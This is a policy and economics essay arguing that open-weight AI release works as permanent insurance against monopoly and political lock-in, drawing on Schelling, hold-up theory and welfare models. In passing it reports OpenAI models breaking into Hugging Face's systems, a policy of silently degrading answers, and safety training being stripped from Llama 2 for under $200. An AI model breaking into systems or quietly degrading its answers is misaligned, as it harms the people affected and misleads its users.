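# Open AI release as an irreversible commitment against monopoly and lock-in

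## What open release is and why its permanence is called insurance

Open release of an AI model means publishing its trained parameters so that anyone can download them and run the model on their own machines. A developer cannot undo this, because once thousands of people hold copies, nobody has a practical way to collect them all. Critics see that permanence as a hazard, since a dangerous model would also stay in circulation. Some supporters consider it the main merit of open release because it provides insurance against a future in which a few companies or governments decide who may use AI and for what.

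### Weights, training and inference

Most current AI models are neural networks, which consist of layers of small, connected processing units. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, defines a weight as the strength of one such connection. During training, the model works through a huge number of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. The result is a very large file of numbers. Anyone with the file, some fairly standard software and enough hardware can run the model.

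A model is trained in two stages. Pre-training gives it general knowledge and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines it for particular uses, with less computing power and more human labour. Running the finished model to answer a question is called inference. This also requires chips, and recent "reasoning" models need more of them because they write out intermediate steps before answering.

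The difference between training compute, the computing power used to build a model, and inference compute, the computing power used to run it, matters throughout the dispute. Someone who downloads a model gets the result of training that another organisation paid for, but not the chips to run it or the means to train the next one. The safety report puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, puts the total cost of a new frontier model (one of the most capable in existence at a given time) in the billions.

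A model has open weights if anyone can download its trained parameters and run them, whether or not the developer also publishes the training data and code. A closed model stays on servers that its developer or a cloud company controls, and users send requests to those servers and receive only the answers. The operator can monitor requests, refuse them, swap in another version, raise the price or close the account. Once someone has downloaded an open model, the developer loses these controls over that copy, although a licence may still constrain users who respect the law.

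People often call open-weight models "open source", which is misleading. Source code is text that programmers write and others can read, correct and rebuild, usually on an ordinary computer. The standard definition of open-source software requires developers to publish it in the form a programmer would prefer for making changes. According to the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, when work on the AI version began, nobody had a clear answer to what that form would be for an AI system. The OECD's *Balancing innovation, transparency and risk in open-weight models* treats openness as a spectrum because a model consists of code, documentation, data and weights, and a developer can publish some of these and withhold the rest.

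Weights on their own are somewhere between a finished program and its source code. Someone who has them can fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on new examples, but cannot tell from them why the model behaves as it does or rebuild it from scratch. Scott Alexander writes in a footnote to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* that he and others objected to OpenAI's plan to be open in 2016 because they assumed that anyone with an open model could become a frontier laboratory. He says it turned out that holders can use a model but not improve it. That is a little too strong, since fine-tuning does improve a model for particular jobs, but a stronger general model usually takes another large training run.

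### The argument from permanence

A company that sells access to a closed model can promise fair prices, and a government can promise to leave lawful users alone, but either may later change course or be replaced by successors who never made the promise. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) quotes Kapoor and colleagues, who call open weights "likely essential" for reducing exposure to "a reversal in corporate strategy".

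A downloaded copy of a model doesn't depend on anyone's promise to maintain access. It keeps working after a change of management, terms or government. Releasing a model now therefore limits what companies and governments can do later, including those that nobody yet has reason to distrust. The copies have to exist before a company or government gains control of AI, since it would then have little reason to permit release, just as a householder has to buy insurance before a fire. People don't need to use the copies much to benefit from them, because a threat to cut them off from one model is weaker if they could switch to another they already have.

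Supporters tend to treat three separate promises as one. One is the promise against confiscation, which is that nobody can switch off a model running on its holder's own hardware. The risk of losing access to a model stopped being hypothetical in June 2026, when the Trump administration effectively forced Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market, according to Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*.

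Open release is meant to protect against censorship by letting whoever holds the model decide what it may be used for. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack logs with commercial closed models, but these refused on security grounds, so it turned to open models it could run itself (Axios, *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, 2026). Konwinski cites an Anthropic policy that could silently degrade answers to users who seemed to be training competing systems. Anthropic reversed the policy after criticism, but Konwinski objected that the company had assumed the decision was its own to make.

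Holders of open weights can also remove restrictions that the developer trained into the model. Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of compute, a result that *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites as evidence of danger. The insurance argument involves the same ability, since a holder can use the same method to remove a political restriction or a safeguard against misuse.

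Open release is meant to protect customers from monopoly. If many firms can host the same model, none of them can dictate its price or terms, and a customer can switch hosts without changing models. This also protects against hold-up, in which a supplier raises its price or tightens its terms after a customer has made investments that depend on it.

Open release is meant to protect against two dangers, which call for different amounts of protection. In a market monopoly, a few companies sell AI, prices are high, and newcomers can't enter. In political lock-in, control over a society has become very hard to reverse. A government might gain such control by commanding the companies that run the models, or a company might gain it by becoming more powerful than the government. An open model somewhat weaker than the best may be enough to limit what AI companies charge for ordinary office work,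 but it is much less clear whether it would restrain a state that has the best models and most of the chips.

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, offers a compact way to see where supporters and critics part. Commey's economic model ranks each release policy $r$ by its social welfare:

$$W(r)=\int_0^\infty e^{-\rho t}\,[\,b_r(t)-H_r(t)\,]\,dt - I_r$$

Here $b_r$ is the flow of benefits, including competition and local control, $H_r$ is the expected flow of harm, and $\rho$ is the rate at which the future is discounted. The last term, $I_r$, is a one-time loss from irreversible effects. In the baseline, Commey gives open release a positive $I_r$, because nobody can recall copied parameters, and sets the term to zero for controlled access. But Commey adds that controlled access can also cause irreversible losses, such as political capture. The insurance argument is in effect that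 the term for controlled access should not be assumed to be zero, because concentrated control may also be impossible to reverse. A fair comparison therefore has to count irreversible losses under both policies. The sizes of those losses are inputs to the model. In the simulations, each of the four policies Commey compares comes out best under some assumptions.

### Who makes the case

*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), an essay by Jeremy Howard of the teaching and research group fast.ai, contains an early version of this argument. In response to proposals to regulate frontier models, Howard argued that anyone with the full version of a powerful model has far more power than someone who can use it only through a restricted service. Rules that leave the full versions with a few established companies would, he argued, give those companies an advantage over everyone else, including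 governments.

In 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, called open source "necessary for a positive AI future", saying it would spread access and keep power from concentrating in a few companies (quoted in Fortune, 2025). At the time, Meta released its leading models more openly than most of its large competitors did. Zuckerberg wrote about this again in a 6,500-word essay in August 2026, published the day Meta released Muse Glimmer, an open model that runs on a personal computer. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (2026), Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future agreed that open models are valuable but objected that only Meta would gain if everyone used Meta's models.

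Dean Ball, a policy writer who worked on the Trump administration's AI action plan, said in March 2026 that anyone entering the fight over control of AI needs a fallback, and that "open weight is the insurance policy". He was speaking with the researcher Nathan Lambert in Interconnects' *Dean Ball on open models and government control*, just after the Department of War had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a step Ball opposed. He said he was drawn into AI policy by a conflict in which people would come to need AI for their speech and daily liberty, while the government would want control of it, partly for legitimate national security reasons and partly for "bad power-seeking reasons".

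Ball also had foreign governments in mind. Officials and civil society groups abroad had told him they feared that an American president angry with Brazil, say, might turn off public services that run on American closed models. But he called the institutions that would sustain open models "deeply under theorized", and said he was hopeful about them in the long run but fairly pessimistic about the next five years.

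Ball wanted protection from the government, whereas the July 2026 industry letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), asks the government for restraint and speaks of American leadership and prosperity. It appeared while the administration was considering limits on Chinese open models, soon after the Beijing company Moonshot AI had released its strong Kimi K3 model for free download. The signatories argue mainly from economics. They write that open weights let organisations build on advanced models without paying frontier prices for every task, spread competition across clouds and chips as well as models, and assure customers that they will not be tied to one provider. They add that concentrating advanced AI in a few closed models creates "single points of failure".

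The signatories also concede "real and distinct risks". The first they name is irreversibility, meaning that after release the developer no longer controls the weights, and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They do not list irreversibility among the benefits, but the assurance they offer customers depends on it. A developer that could recall its weights could use that power to demand better terms from the people who rely on them.

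About two dozen companies and groups signed the letter at first, and by 3 August Microsoft counted more than 270. Many have an obvious commercial interest. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, so every additional capable model adds demand. Forlini notes that Nvidia has a further reason to sign because OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to depend less on its chips. Replit builds products on other companies' models and would like them to be cheaper, and its president, Michele Catasta, welcomed the price pressure from Chinese releases. OpenAI, which sells mostly closed models, signed later, and Forlini suspects that it worries about Washington deciding which models companies may offer. These interests don't make the letter's claims false, but members that want abundant models may not want abundant compute, which several of them sell. The letter does ask policymakers to widen access to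 compute for startups and researchers.

Anthropic, which also sells closed models and did not sign, has an interest on the other side. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a statement Anthropic published on 27 July. He opposed a ban and agreed that open weights give customers more control and strengthen competition "at least for some use cases", but disputed the claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His main fear, which bears directly on political lock-in, is that an authoritarian government will build models stronger than America's and use them for lasting military superiority or deep repression. Amodei writes that this danger does not depend on whether the government releases the models with open weights, and that the most dangerous model may be trained in secret and given only to the Chinese army and state security ministry. He does not discuss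 whether open copies of other models would protect anyone against such a state. A defender of the insurance argument would have to maintain that people are still better off with a weaker model than with none.

### Four conditions

Open release works as insurance only if copies of the models persist (permanence), their holders can run them (usability), the models are good enough (adequacy), and newer ones keep coming (renewal).

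Supporters and critics agree most readily on permanence. The letter, Amodei's reply and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* all treat release as irreversible. Permanence still depends on people keeping copies in enough places that no single authority can reach them all.

Using an openly released model takes hardware and skill. Lambert guessed off the cuff that an open model with two trillion parameters would need about eighty servers of Nvidia H100 chips, at perhaps $100,000 a day, and the expertise to turn raw weights into a working system. Commey distinguishes release from usability mathematically, with a separate delay between a model's release and when a given group can use it effectively.

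Whether a model is an adequate substitute depends on how it compares with the frontier and on the job. In Commey's example, a model can be adequate for finding software flaws but not for carrying out an intrusion on its own. Ball suspects that a large share of consumer use is glorified web search, where a weaker model may do nearly as well. The same shortfall could matter a great deal in a contest with an opponent who has the strongest models.

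Renewal depends on someone paying to train new models and then giving them away. Ball did not think companies would keep doing this out of goodwill, and Lambert found it hard to see where the money would come from once a model costs far more than $100 million. Konwinski wants a research commons with public and philanthropic funding, but expects that even a well-funded one would fall short of the largest private budgets. Some open models also depend on distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. The letter defends distillation as ordinary practice, while Amodei wants a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, so this intellectual property dispute could determine how quickly open models improve.

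Each condition can fail while the others hold. A model may survive on ten thousand disks whose owners cannot afford to run it. It may run cheaply everywhere but be too weak to compete where its holders need it to. Or it may be excellent in the year of its release and have no successor. These failures threaten some of the promises more than others. A hospital that wants protection from a sudden shut-off may be content for years with an old model on its own servers, while protection from monopoly needs a steady supply of new models that buyers would accept in place of the best closed product.

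## Economic theory of release as a commitment

A developer or its customers can gain when a release can't be taken back, even though being unable to reverse a decision is normally a disadvantage. Economists studying wage negotiations, house sales and the licensing of new products worked out the reason decades before large language models existed.

### Binding oneself

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) that a negotiator can gain strength by giving up freedom of choice. Much later, he recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that he had the idea in graduate school and then kept seeing it in foreign-aid and military negotiations.

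One of his examples is a house worth $20,000 to the buyer. The buyer wants to pay $16,000, but announcing that as his limit achieves little because the seller knows he would go higher. Suppose he makes an enforceable bet with a third person and must forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would then cost him $22,000, which is more than the house is worth to him. He now has a real reason to refuse any price above $16,000, so the seller can only accept his offer or lose the sale.

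The bet works only if the buyer cannot get out of it and the seller can see that he cannot. Schelling noticed that the seller might offer the third person a small sum to cancel the bet. If the buyer had bet with many people, bringing them all into the negotiation might cost too much. A developer that regretted releasing open weights would likewise have to find everyone with a copy, including people it has never heard of, and pay each one to delete it. The commitment is also easy to see, since anyone can check that the file is available to download.

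Open release is closer to what Schelling called a promise, a commitment made to the other party in a bargain, than to the threats and final offers that much of his essay concerns. People use those to get more at someone else's expense. He pointed out that textbooks list the right to be sued among the privileges of a corporation. This right is useful because a company that nobody could sue would struggle to borrow money or sign a contract. A developer that can withdraw its model at any time has a milder form of this problem with customers who would need the model for years.

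Giving up control can also protect the person who gives it up. Schelling mentions trucks with signs warning that the driver cannot control the alarm and lock, which leaves a robber little reason to threaten the driver. Similarly, officials who want a published model removed gain little by pressuring its developer, who cannot recall it, and would have to pursue whoever hosts or holds the copies. Schelling thought the best defence against a threat was to act before anyone could make it. This favours early release, because a developer that is still deciding can give in to pressure.

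### Hold-up and the invited competitor

A hospital that wants to use AI has to connect a model to its records, test it and train its staff. Once it has spent the money, it risks hold-up, in which the supplier exploits the hospital's dependence to demand better terms. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006), a survey of research on switching costs, describes the resulting pattern as "bargain-then-ripoff" pricing, where the supplier charges little to attract customers and a lot once they depend on it.

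Hold-up doesn't always do damage. If suppliers compete hard for new customers, the early discount can make up for the later overcharge. A supplier could even pay customers to adopt its product. But such payments attract people who take the money and never use the product, and early discounts often fail to offset what customers expect to lose later. Some customers who foresee this loss never invest, so the supplier loses sales because it cannot commit to not overcharging them later.

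Farrell and Gallini (1988), in *Second-Sourcing as a Commitment*, showed that a monopolist can profit by inviting a competitor. In their model, customers pay a setup cost to adopt a new product, and the monopolist cannot guarantee low prices afterward. If the monopolist commits to facing competition later, for instance by licensing a second supplier, customers can expect low prices even if it would by then prefer to raise them. More customers adopt, and the extra sales can be worth more than the profit the monopolist gives up. The result requires large setup costs. When they are small, the monopolist can typically earn as much without the commitment.

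Shepard's *Licensing to Enhance Demand for New Technologies* (1987) makes a similar argument about quality. In its model, buyers and sellers can write a price into a contract but cannot specify quality. A lone supplier's promise of good quality is therefore not credible, whereas licensed competitors push one another to keep quality up. This fits AI rather well, because a contract can easily fix the price of a thousand words of output, but it is much harder to specify how careful the answers will be or which requests the operator will refuse. Someone who has downloaded a model knows that it will not change unless they change it.

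Software companies face a related problem when they build on someone else's product. *On Platforms, Incomplete Contracts, and Open Source Software* (Niedermayer, 2007) considers a firm that owns a platform, such as an operating system, and needs another firm to write an application for it. Once the application exists, the platform's owner has an incentive to take the profits, as Netscape claimed Microsoft had done with Netscape's browser on Windows. Niedermayer argues that making the platform open source works as a warranty against this. A company that builds a coding assistant on a closed model runs the same risk if the model's developer also sells a coding assistant. Open weights would stop the developer from cutting off the company's access to the model, but not from selling a better assistant.

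Open release turns everyone with enough chips into a potential second supplier. Unlike a licensed second supplier, who can be charged royalties, someone who downloads the weights for free pays the developer nothing. The timing can also differ, because in Farrell and Gallini's analysis competition arrives only after the monopolist has had the market to itself for a time. Developers can imitate this delay by selling access first and publishing the weights afterwards, but Commey records a gap of only eleven days for Moonshot's Kimi K3.

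An irrevocable licence makes the same commitment in law. The Apache License 2.0, which OpenAI chose for its gpt-oss models in 2025, grants a perpetual and irrevocable copyright permission. Its patent permission ends for a user who sues someone on the ground that the licensed work infringes a patent. The MIT License, which DeepSeek chose for its R1 model, has no clause on revocation. Revocability matters because the most useful second suppliers are large cloud companies, which obey licences. If a developer could forbid commercial hosting at a month's notice, copies of the model would survive, but customers who need a lawful supplier would have no alternative to the developer.

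### A worked example

A calculation shows how the protection works and how it can fail. Suppose a closed model is worth $v = 100$ to a customer over the life of a project. An open model is worth less, $v_o = 80$, and costs $c = 30$ to run. The customer must first spend $F = 40$ to build AI into its business, and that integration works with both models.

Once the customer has spent the 40, it could switch to the open model and get $v_o - c = 50$. It will stay with the closed supplier only if that leaves it at least as well off, so the highest price the supplier can charge is

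$$p_{\max} = v - (v_o - c) = 100 - 50 = 50$$

At that price the customer gets $100 - 50 - 40 = 10$ from the whole project. It can work this out in advance, so it goes ahead. Suppose computing power becomes scarce and $c$ rises to 60. Switching would yield only 20, so the supplier can charge 80. The customer would end up with $100 - 80 - 40 = -20$, so it doesn't build.

| Situation | Highest price of the closed model | Customer's net gain | Does the customer build? |
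|---|---|---|---|
| No open model exists | 100 | −40 | No |
| Open model costs 30 to run | 50 | 10 | Yes |
| Open model costs 40 to run | 60 | 0 | Indifferent |
| Open model costs 60 to run | 80 | −20 | No |

The open model's weights are the same in the last three rows, and they remain free to download. More expensive compute alone removed the protection.

At the highest price, the customer's net gain is $v_o - c - F$. This doesn't depend on the closed model's value, because its supplier takes everything above what the customer could get elsewhere. The customer's protection therefore depends on the open model's quality and running cost, and in this example it disappears when $c$ exceeds 40.

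The table also shows Farrell and Gallini's result. Without an open model, the closed supplier could charge 100 but would have no customer. With an open model, it sells at 50. Its interests still differ from the customer's, because it would earn most if the open model cost just under 40 to run, which is just low enough to persuade the customer to build. A closed supplier may therefore welcome a mediocre open competitor but resist a good one.

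A customer does worse if $c$ rises from 30 to 60 after it has built, because it cannot recover its investment of 40, so it pays 80 and loses 20 overall. Customers have to guess the cost of computing power years ahead before they invest. If a cloud company has market power, $c$ also includes its profit margin, so a customer that escapes hold-up by the model's developer may still face it from the owner of the chips. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *The AI Market Will Not Belong to Five Models*, sees a similar pattern in the history of open software, where giving away one layer moved the profits to the layer next to it. Kubernetes, a free system for managing software across many machines, helped the big cloud companies sell managed services.

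The example assumes a single closed supplier with all the bargaining power. If several closed suppliers compete, prices may stay well below the cap without an open model, and the open model matters mainly as protection in case the suppliers merge or stop competing.

It also assumes that all of the customer's work carries over to another model. Ramakrishnan, who runs an AI insurance business, doubts that this is usually true. A working application may depend on how one model uses tools, responds to prompts and fails. He would measure a company's right to leave by the weeks of engineering needed to move its live traffic. If moving costs an extra $s$, the closed supplier can charge $50 + s$ and the customer's gain falls to $10 - s$. If $s$ is 15, the customer loses 5. It would do better to start with the open model and gain 10, so a closed supplier that makes leaving difficult can lose the sale.

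*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines how a developer would respond to this. In the paper's setup, a developer sets a fee and decides how much technical information, and how many tools and rights, to release. A customer adapts the developer's model and gets better at it with practice, and later a rival model arrives. Practice makes it easier for the customer to stay, while the released material makes it easier to leave. When practice teaches the customer little, the developer is fully open, charges a high fee and lets the customer go. When practice teaches more, the customer becomes worth keeping, so the developer withholds some of the material that would help it leave. When practice teaches more still, the developer lowers the fee to encourage early practice, and it can be more open because the customer's experience now ties it to the model.

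A rule requiring full openness can backfire in this last situation. Because the developer can no longer keep the customer, it has no reason to start with a low fee and charges more. Xu and colleagues call this an openness trap when the early loss to society exceeds the later gain from easier switching. The trap can disappear if customers can take their experience with them to another AI model. In the economic model, a fully open developer still collects a usage fee, which a developer that gives its weights away cannot do. The trap therefore applies more to disclosure rules than to free releases.

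### The next version and the rival's model

Releasing a model binds its developer only for that version. People who downloaded Llama still have its weights, but this did not oblige Meta to publish the weights of Muse Spark in 2026. Schelling explains that when no one can enforce a promise, people build trust by splitting a large bargain into small ones, and each side behaves well because it wants the next bargain to happen. A developer that has published every model for three years has earned some trust this way, but it loses its reason to continue publishing once it gains more from secrecy than from a good reputation.

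In the example, suppose releases stop and the closed model improves until it is worth 150, while the open one stays at 80. The closed supplier can now charge 100, and the customer still gains 10. The old open model guarantees the customer that minimum, but the supplier takes all the benefit of the improvement. The minimum may not last, because if the customer's competitors use better models, an old one may no longer win it any business. Once $v_o$ falls below 70, a new customer has no reason to build.

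Farrell and Gallini's argument concerns a monopolist that chooses to face competition and profits from the trust this creates. In much of the debate, however, the open model comes from a rival of the closed developer. The closed developer has made no promise, so it is free to make switching harder or lobby for restrictions on the rival. Its prices are lower for as long as the rival's model is good enough, and the rival hasn't promised to keep publishing its models either.

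A developer that opens its own best model makes a much stronger commitment. In the example, $v_o$ would then equal 100, the highest price would fall to the running cost of 30, and the customer would gain 30. The developer would only recover its hosting costs from selling access, unless it could run the model more cheaply than others. Farrell and Klemperer note that sellers of an open product cannot recover money they lost on low early prices, and a developer would have the same difficulty recovering its training costs. It would therefore need to make money from something else, such as chips, advertising or cloud services.

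The theory of contestable markets offers some reassurance about hosting. William Baumol and other economists argued in the early 1980s that even a lone supplier will keep its prices down if a newcomer can enter the market, undercut it and leave without losing its investment. In *Open weights are quietly closing up*, Alderson applies the idea loosely to AI and compares open models to generic drugs. Alderson expects that a huge number of people would switch, especially for less demanding work, if the leading laboratories raised their prices fivefold overnight. Observed prices are a better test than this judgement about what customers would do.

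Alderson also concedes that the theory assumes almost no unrecoverable costs, whereas most of the cost of training a frontier model is unrecoverable. Hosting comes closer to meeting the assumption, because a firm can rent chips, download a published model, start selling access and stop a few months later. An open model can therefore make hosting contestable while training remains as hard to enter as before. Hosting stays contestable only if newcomers can rent chips on terms close to those that established firms get.

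### The price of permanence

A developer that can withdraw a model can use this power to exploit its customers, but also to pull a model that turns out to help people build weapons. Publishing the weights permanently gives up both uses, whether the release proves beneficial or harmful.

A developer can also release a closed model later, but it cannot close a model it has already released. Farrell and Klemperer make a similar point about technical standards, where committing early means giving up the value of waiting, even if the choice was the best one given the information available. A developer that releases a model before anyone knows what people can make it do gives up all of that value. But while the developer waits, its customers remain exposed to lock-in, and it can break a promise to release the model later.

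Profit is a poor guide to which releases are worth the risk. As Commey points out, a laboratory that earns money from restricted access may restrict more than is good for society. Another may release too much to undercut a competitor or establish its model as a standard, while other people suffer the harm from misuse.

As a compromise modeled on older forms of second-sourcing, a developer could license its weights privately to several competing cloud companies. Customers could then choose between suppliers without the weights being public. Commey suggests something similar for emergencies, with operators of critical infrastructure keeping a vetted, unpublished model on their own systems. But relying on a few licensees has the same weakness as Schelling's single bet. The developer might buy them out, and a government could order them all to stop. Adding more copies would make the commitment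 harder to undo, but it would also make a dangerous model harder to contain.

### Commey's welfare model

Commey's 2026 model quantifies this trade-off for a laboratory that already has an AI model useful for both attack and defence. The laboratory can keep control of access, give selected defenders an early copy before publishing the weights, publish at once with safeguards, or publish at once with few restrictions.

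The effect of releasing a model depends on who would otherwise lack access to a comparable one. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies, can steal a withheld model, copy its abilities by distillation or use a comparable foreign release. Defenders spread across many organisations can also look for substitutes, but they usually have fewer resources. Opportunistic attackers mostly use what is easy to get.

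Commey assumes that sophisticated adversaries ($S$) and defenders ($D$) each find an adequate substitute at a random time, with a constant rate $\lambda_i$ per year for group $i$. The average wait is then $1/\lambda_i$. The baseline rates of 0.95 for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders mean average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. With future time discounted at rate $\rho$, the expected time that a group has the capability while the laboratory withholds the model is

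$$A_i=\frac{\lambda_i}{\rho(\lambda_i+\rho)}$$

This rises with $\lambda_i$, so withholding gives adversaries an advantage whenever they find substitutes faster than defenders do. At the baseline discount rate of 0.35, adversaries have about 2.09 discounted years with the capability and defenders 1.90, out of a maximum of 2.86.

Immediate release adds an expected $q_i e^{-\lambda_i t}$ to what group $i$ can do at time $t$, where $q_i$ is the model's usefulness to that group and $\lambda_i$ is the rate at which the group finds substitutes. If the model is equally useful to defenders and adversaries, whichever group finds substitutes more slowly gains more. In one of Commey's counterexamples, defenders find substitutes much faster, and release gives adversaries about 3.7 times as much extra capability as defenders after a year. Opportunistic attackers, who have few substitutes, gain nearly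 the full $q_i$. Comparing how fast the groups find substitutes is therefore not enough to decide whether to release.

To rank the options overall, Commey assumes that harm rises more than proportionally with the gap between attackers and defenders, and assigns one-time irreversible losses of 0.38 to release with safeguards and 0.52 to release with few restrictions. At the baseline, giving defenders early access and publishing after 1.72 years has the highest welfare score, −1.067. Immediate release with safeguards scores −1.112, controlled access −1.459, and release with few restrictions −1.955.

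The winning policy assumes that the laboratory can commit itself to publishing on the announced date, which Schelling would have questioned. Once customers are paying for exclusive access, the laboratory has a strong incentive to delay. If breaking the promise led to roughly the same result as controlled access, immediate release with safeguards would be the better policy on these scores once the chance of a broken promise reached about 11%.

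Commey then varied thirteen inputs over 2,048 combinations. Release with safeguards was best in 43.6% of them, early access for defenders in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and release with few restrictions in 6.8%. Controlled access was best in 2.5% of cases in the lowest quarter of the range for opportunistic misuse and 38.2% in the highest. The insurance argument depends on another input, the irreversible loss from controlled access. Controlled access was best in 25.8% of cases in the lowest quarter of that input's range and 12.7% in the highest.

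These percentages depend on the input ranges Commey chose, so they are not probabilities that a policy is right. Controlled access won 7.7% of cases with narrower ranges and 32.3% with wider ones, nearly as many as release with safeguards at 33.4%. The input values are illustrative, and nobody has measured the most important ones, such as how long real adversaries and defenders take to find substitutes. The model counts censorship and sudden withdrawal of access, two of the dangers that open release is meant to insure against, only as part of lump sums that the analyst supplies. It also treats a substitute as either adequate or not, so the substitute does not lose value as frontier models improve.

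Calculations of this kind can expose a bad inference, such as the step from "adversaries will get it anyway" to "so publish it". They can also identify which facts would change the answer, but those facts have to come from elsewhere.

In another set of runs, Commey gave adversaries and defenders the file on the same day but delayed each group's effective use of it by up to nine months. Immediate release with safeguards beat early access for defenders only when defenders were using the model effectively before sophisticated adversaries were. That condition could be hard to meet. Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3 on at least 64 linked AI chips, which a state agency can obtain far more easily than a volunteer who maintains free software.

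## Theory of power when everyone has the model but not the compute

A volunteer and a state agency can download the same open model on the same day, but the agency may run ten thousand copies while the volunteer runs one. How far the volunteer's copy protects anyone from the agency depends on how much the agency gains from the other 9,999. People were arguing about openness and power before such models existed, and at first the cost of running AI was only a small part of the argument.

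### The early debate

OpenAI began in December 2015 with the stated aim of spreading AI as widely as possible. The journalist Steven Levy asked its co-chairs, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, whether this would also empower a "Dr. Evil". Altman answered that most people are good and that "many, many AIs" would work to stop the occasional bad actor, whereas nothing would counteract a single, vastly more powerful AI in the wrong hands.

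Scott Alexander's *Should AI Be Open?* (Slate Star Codex, 2015) quoted this exchange and attacked it. Alexander imagined a careful developer, Dr. Good, racing a careless one, Dr. Amoral. If Dr. Good publishes the principles of advanced AI before finishing the safety tests, Dr. Amoral can download them and skip the tests, so the most careless person in the world sets the pace. Alexander conceded that OpenAI's plan would make sense if AI improved slowly and stayed easy to control, because the main worry would then be who controlled a large number of roughly equal systems. He was not very worried about a company seizing power, since he expected the government to intervene long before any company became its equal. He said little about a government using AI against its own citizens, which is what Dean Ball fears.

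Alexander's essay mentions hardware but leaves out its cost. Dr. Amoral puts the plans into "his supercomputer", and getting from human-level to superhuman AI may just mean adding a zero to the number of simulated neurons in the program. In practice, that extra zero would require roughly ten times as many calculations.

Others paid more attention to the hardware. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, warned in an early email quoted by Willison (2024) that publishing everything could help someone unscrupulous with an "overwhelming amount of hardware" to build an unsafe AI. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. Hibbard (2016), who was campaigning for openness and against secret, large-scale AI projects, replied to Alexander in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* that the first human-level AI would need large-scale computing.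 Some people worried about AI safety shared his concern, and Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, called the fear of concentrated power justified.

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that if every developer has the same algorithms, the remaining differences between them come mainly from unequal computing power and data. Influence over advanced AI would then follow existing wealth and power, since money buys computing power and governments can control it to some extent. This did not especially alarm Bostrom, because he thought a single company was more likely to get far ahead through a secret breakthrough than by acquiring most of the world's computing power, which he described as "fairly widely distributed". On that assumption, openness makes it less likely that a small group gains control of the future. If a few organisations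 hold most of the chips, the same reasoning implies that they would have most of the influence even if everyone had the algorithms.

Bostrom also saw that a policy of publishing early and then becoming secretive before AI becomes dangerous would not be a credible commitment to share the benefits. He acknowledged that an irreversible commitment might cover only some of the ingredients of AI and leave computing power privately owned.

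Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten in 2026 that open release had alarmed him early on because he pictured AI as algorithms that could leak and did not yet know about scaling. If having a model doesn't make its holder a frontier laboratory, open release is less dangerous than he thought, but it also gives weaker protection against monopoly. He now takes some comfort from the closed frontier's lead of about six months, because the owners of closed models could use that time to prepare defences against a dangerous open one. They could equally use the better model during that time to strengthen their own position.

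### Copies and output

A simple model shows what the contest between the volunteer and the agency depends on. Let $C$ be the compute someone holds and $k$ the compute that one copy of the AI model needs to run. The number of copies $N$ and their total output $Y$ are then

$$N=\frac{C}{k},\qquad Y=qN^b$$

where $q$ is the quality of the AI model, measured as the output of a single copy, and $b$ describes how output grows as copies are added. For two sides, the ratio of their outputs is

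$$\frac{Y_1}{Y_2}=\frac{q_1}{q_2}\left(\frac{C_1/k_1}{C_2/k_2}\right)^b$$

If both sides run identical weights equally efficiently, $q$ and $k$ cancel and only compute and $b$ remain. A side with ten times the compute produces $10^1=10$ times as much when $b=1$ and $10^{0.5}\approx 3.2$ times as much when $b=0.5$. Doubling the number of copies doubles the output when $b=1$ but adds only 41% when $b=0.5$.

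| The richer side has | $b=0.25$ | $b=0.5$ | $b=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times the compute, same model | 1.8 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 100 times the compute, same model | 3.2 | 10 | 100 |
| 10 times the compute, private model twice as good | 3.6 | 6.3 | 20 |

*Output of the richer side as a multiple of the poorer side's.*

The value of $b$ depends on how well a task divides among many workers. Checking software for flaws divides well because each copy can take a different file, so $b$ may stay close to 1 until the copies have found most of the flaws they can find. After that, more copies achieve almost nothing. Persuasion is limited by its audience. A campaign's first thousand copies may talk to voters nobody had reached, while the next thousand compete for the same voters' attention.

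For research, it is harder to say whether $b$ is above or below 1. Copies working on the same problem tend to repeat one another's work, some steps have to wait for earlier ones, and experiments may need compute that the copies themselves are using. All of this pushes $b$ below 1. But a footnote in Bostrom's paper shows how it can also rise above 1. Suppose a project needs several key ideas, and a lone researcher has a 1% chance of finding each of them in the time available. A team of ten has a 9.6% chance of finding each one. If the project needs only one idea, the team is 9.6 times as likely to succeed as the lone researcher. If it needs three, the team is about 870 times as likely, because its advantage multiplies with every idea.

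Publishing discoveries reduces that advantage, because the loner no longer has to find all three ideas. This benefit comes from sharing research methods, and releasing only the weights reveals little about them.

Compute can also make each copy better, because a reasoning model given more time often produces better answers. In the formula, the side with more compute raises $k$ to raise $q$. A holder with few chips has the same file but gets worse work out of it. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, concluded that a rapid shift of compute toward running models for users would "somewhat lower" the importance of open-weight models. An earlier version, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), did not include "somewhat".

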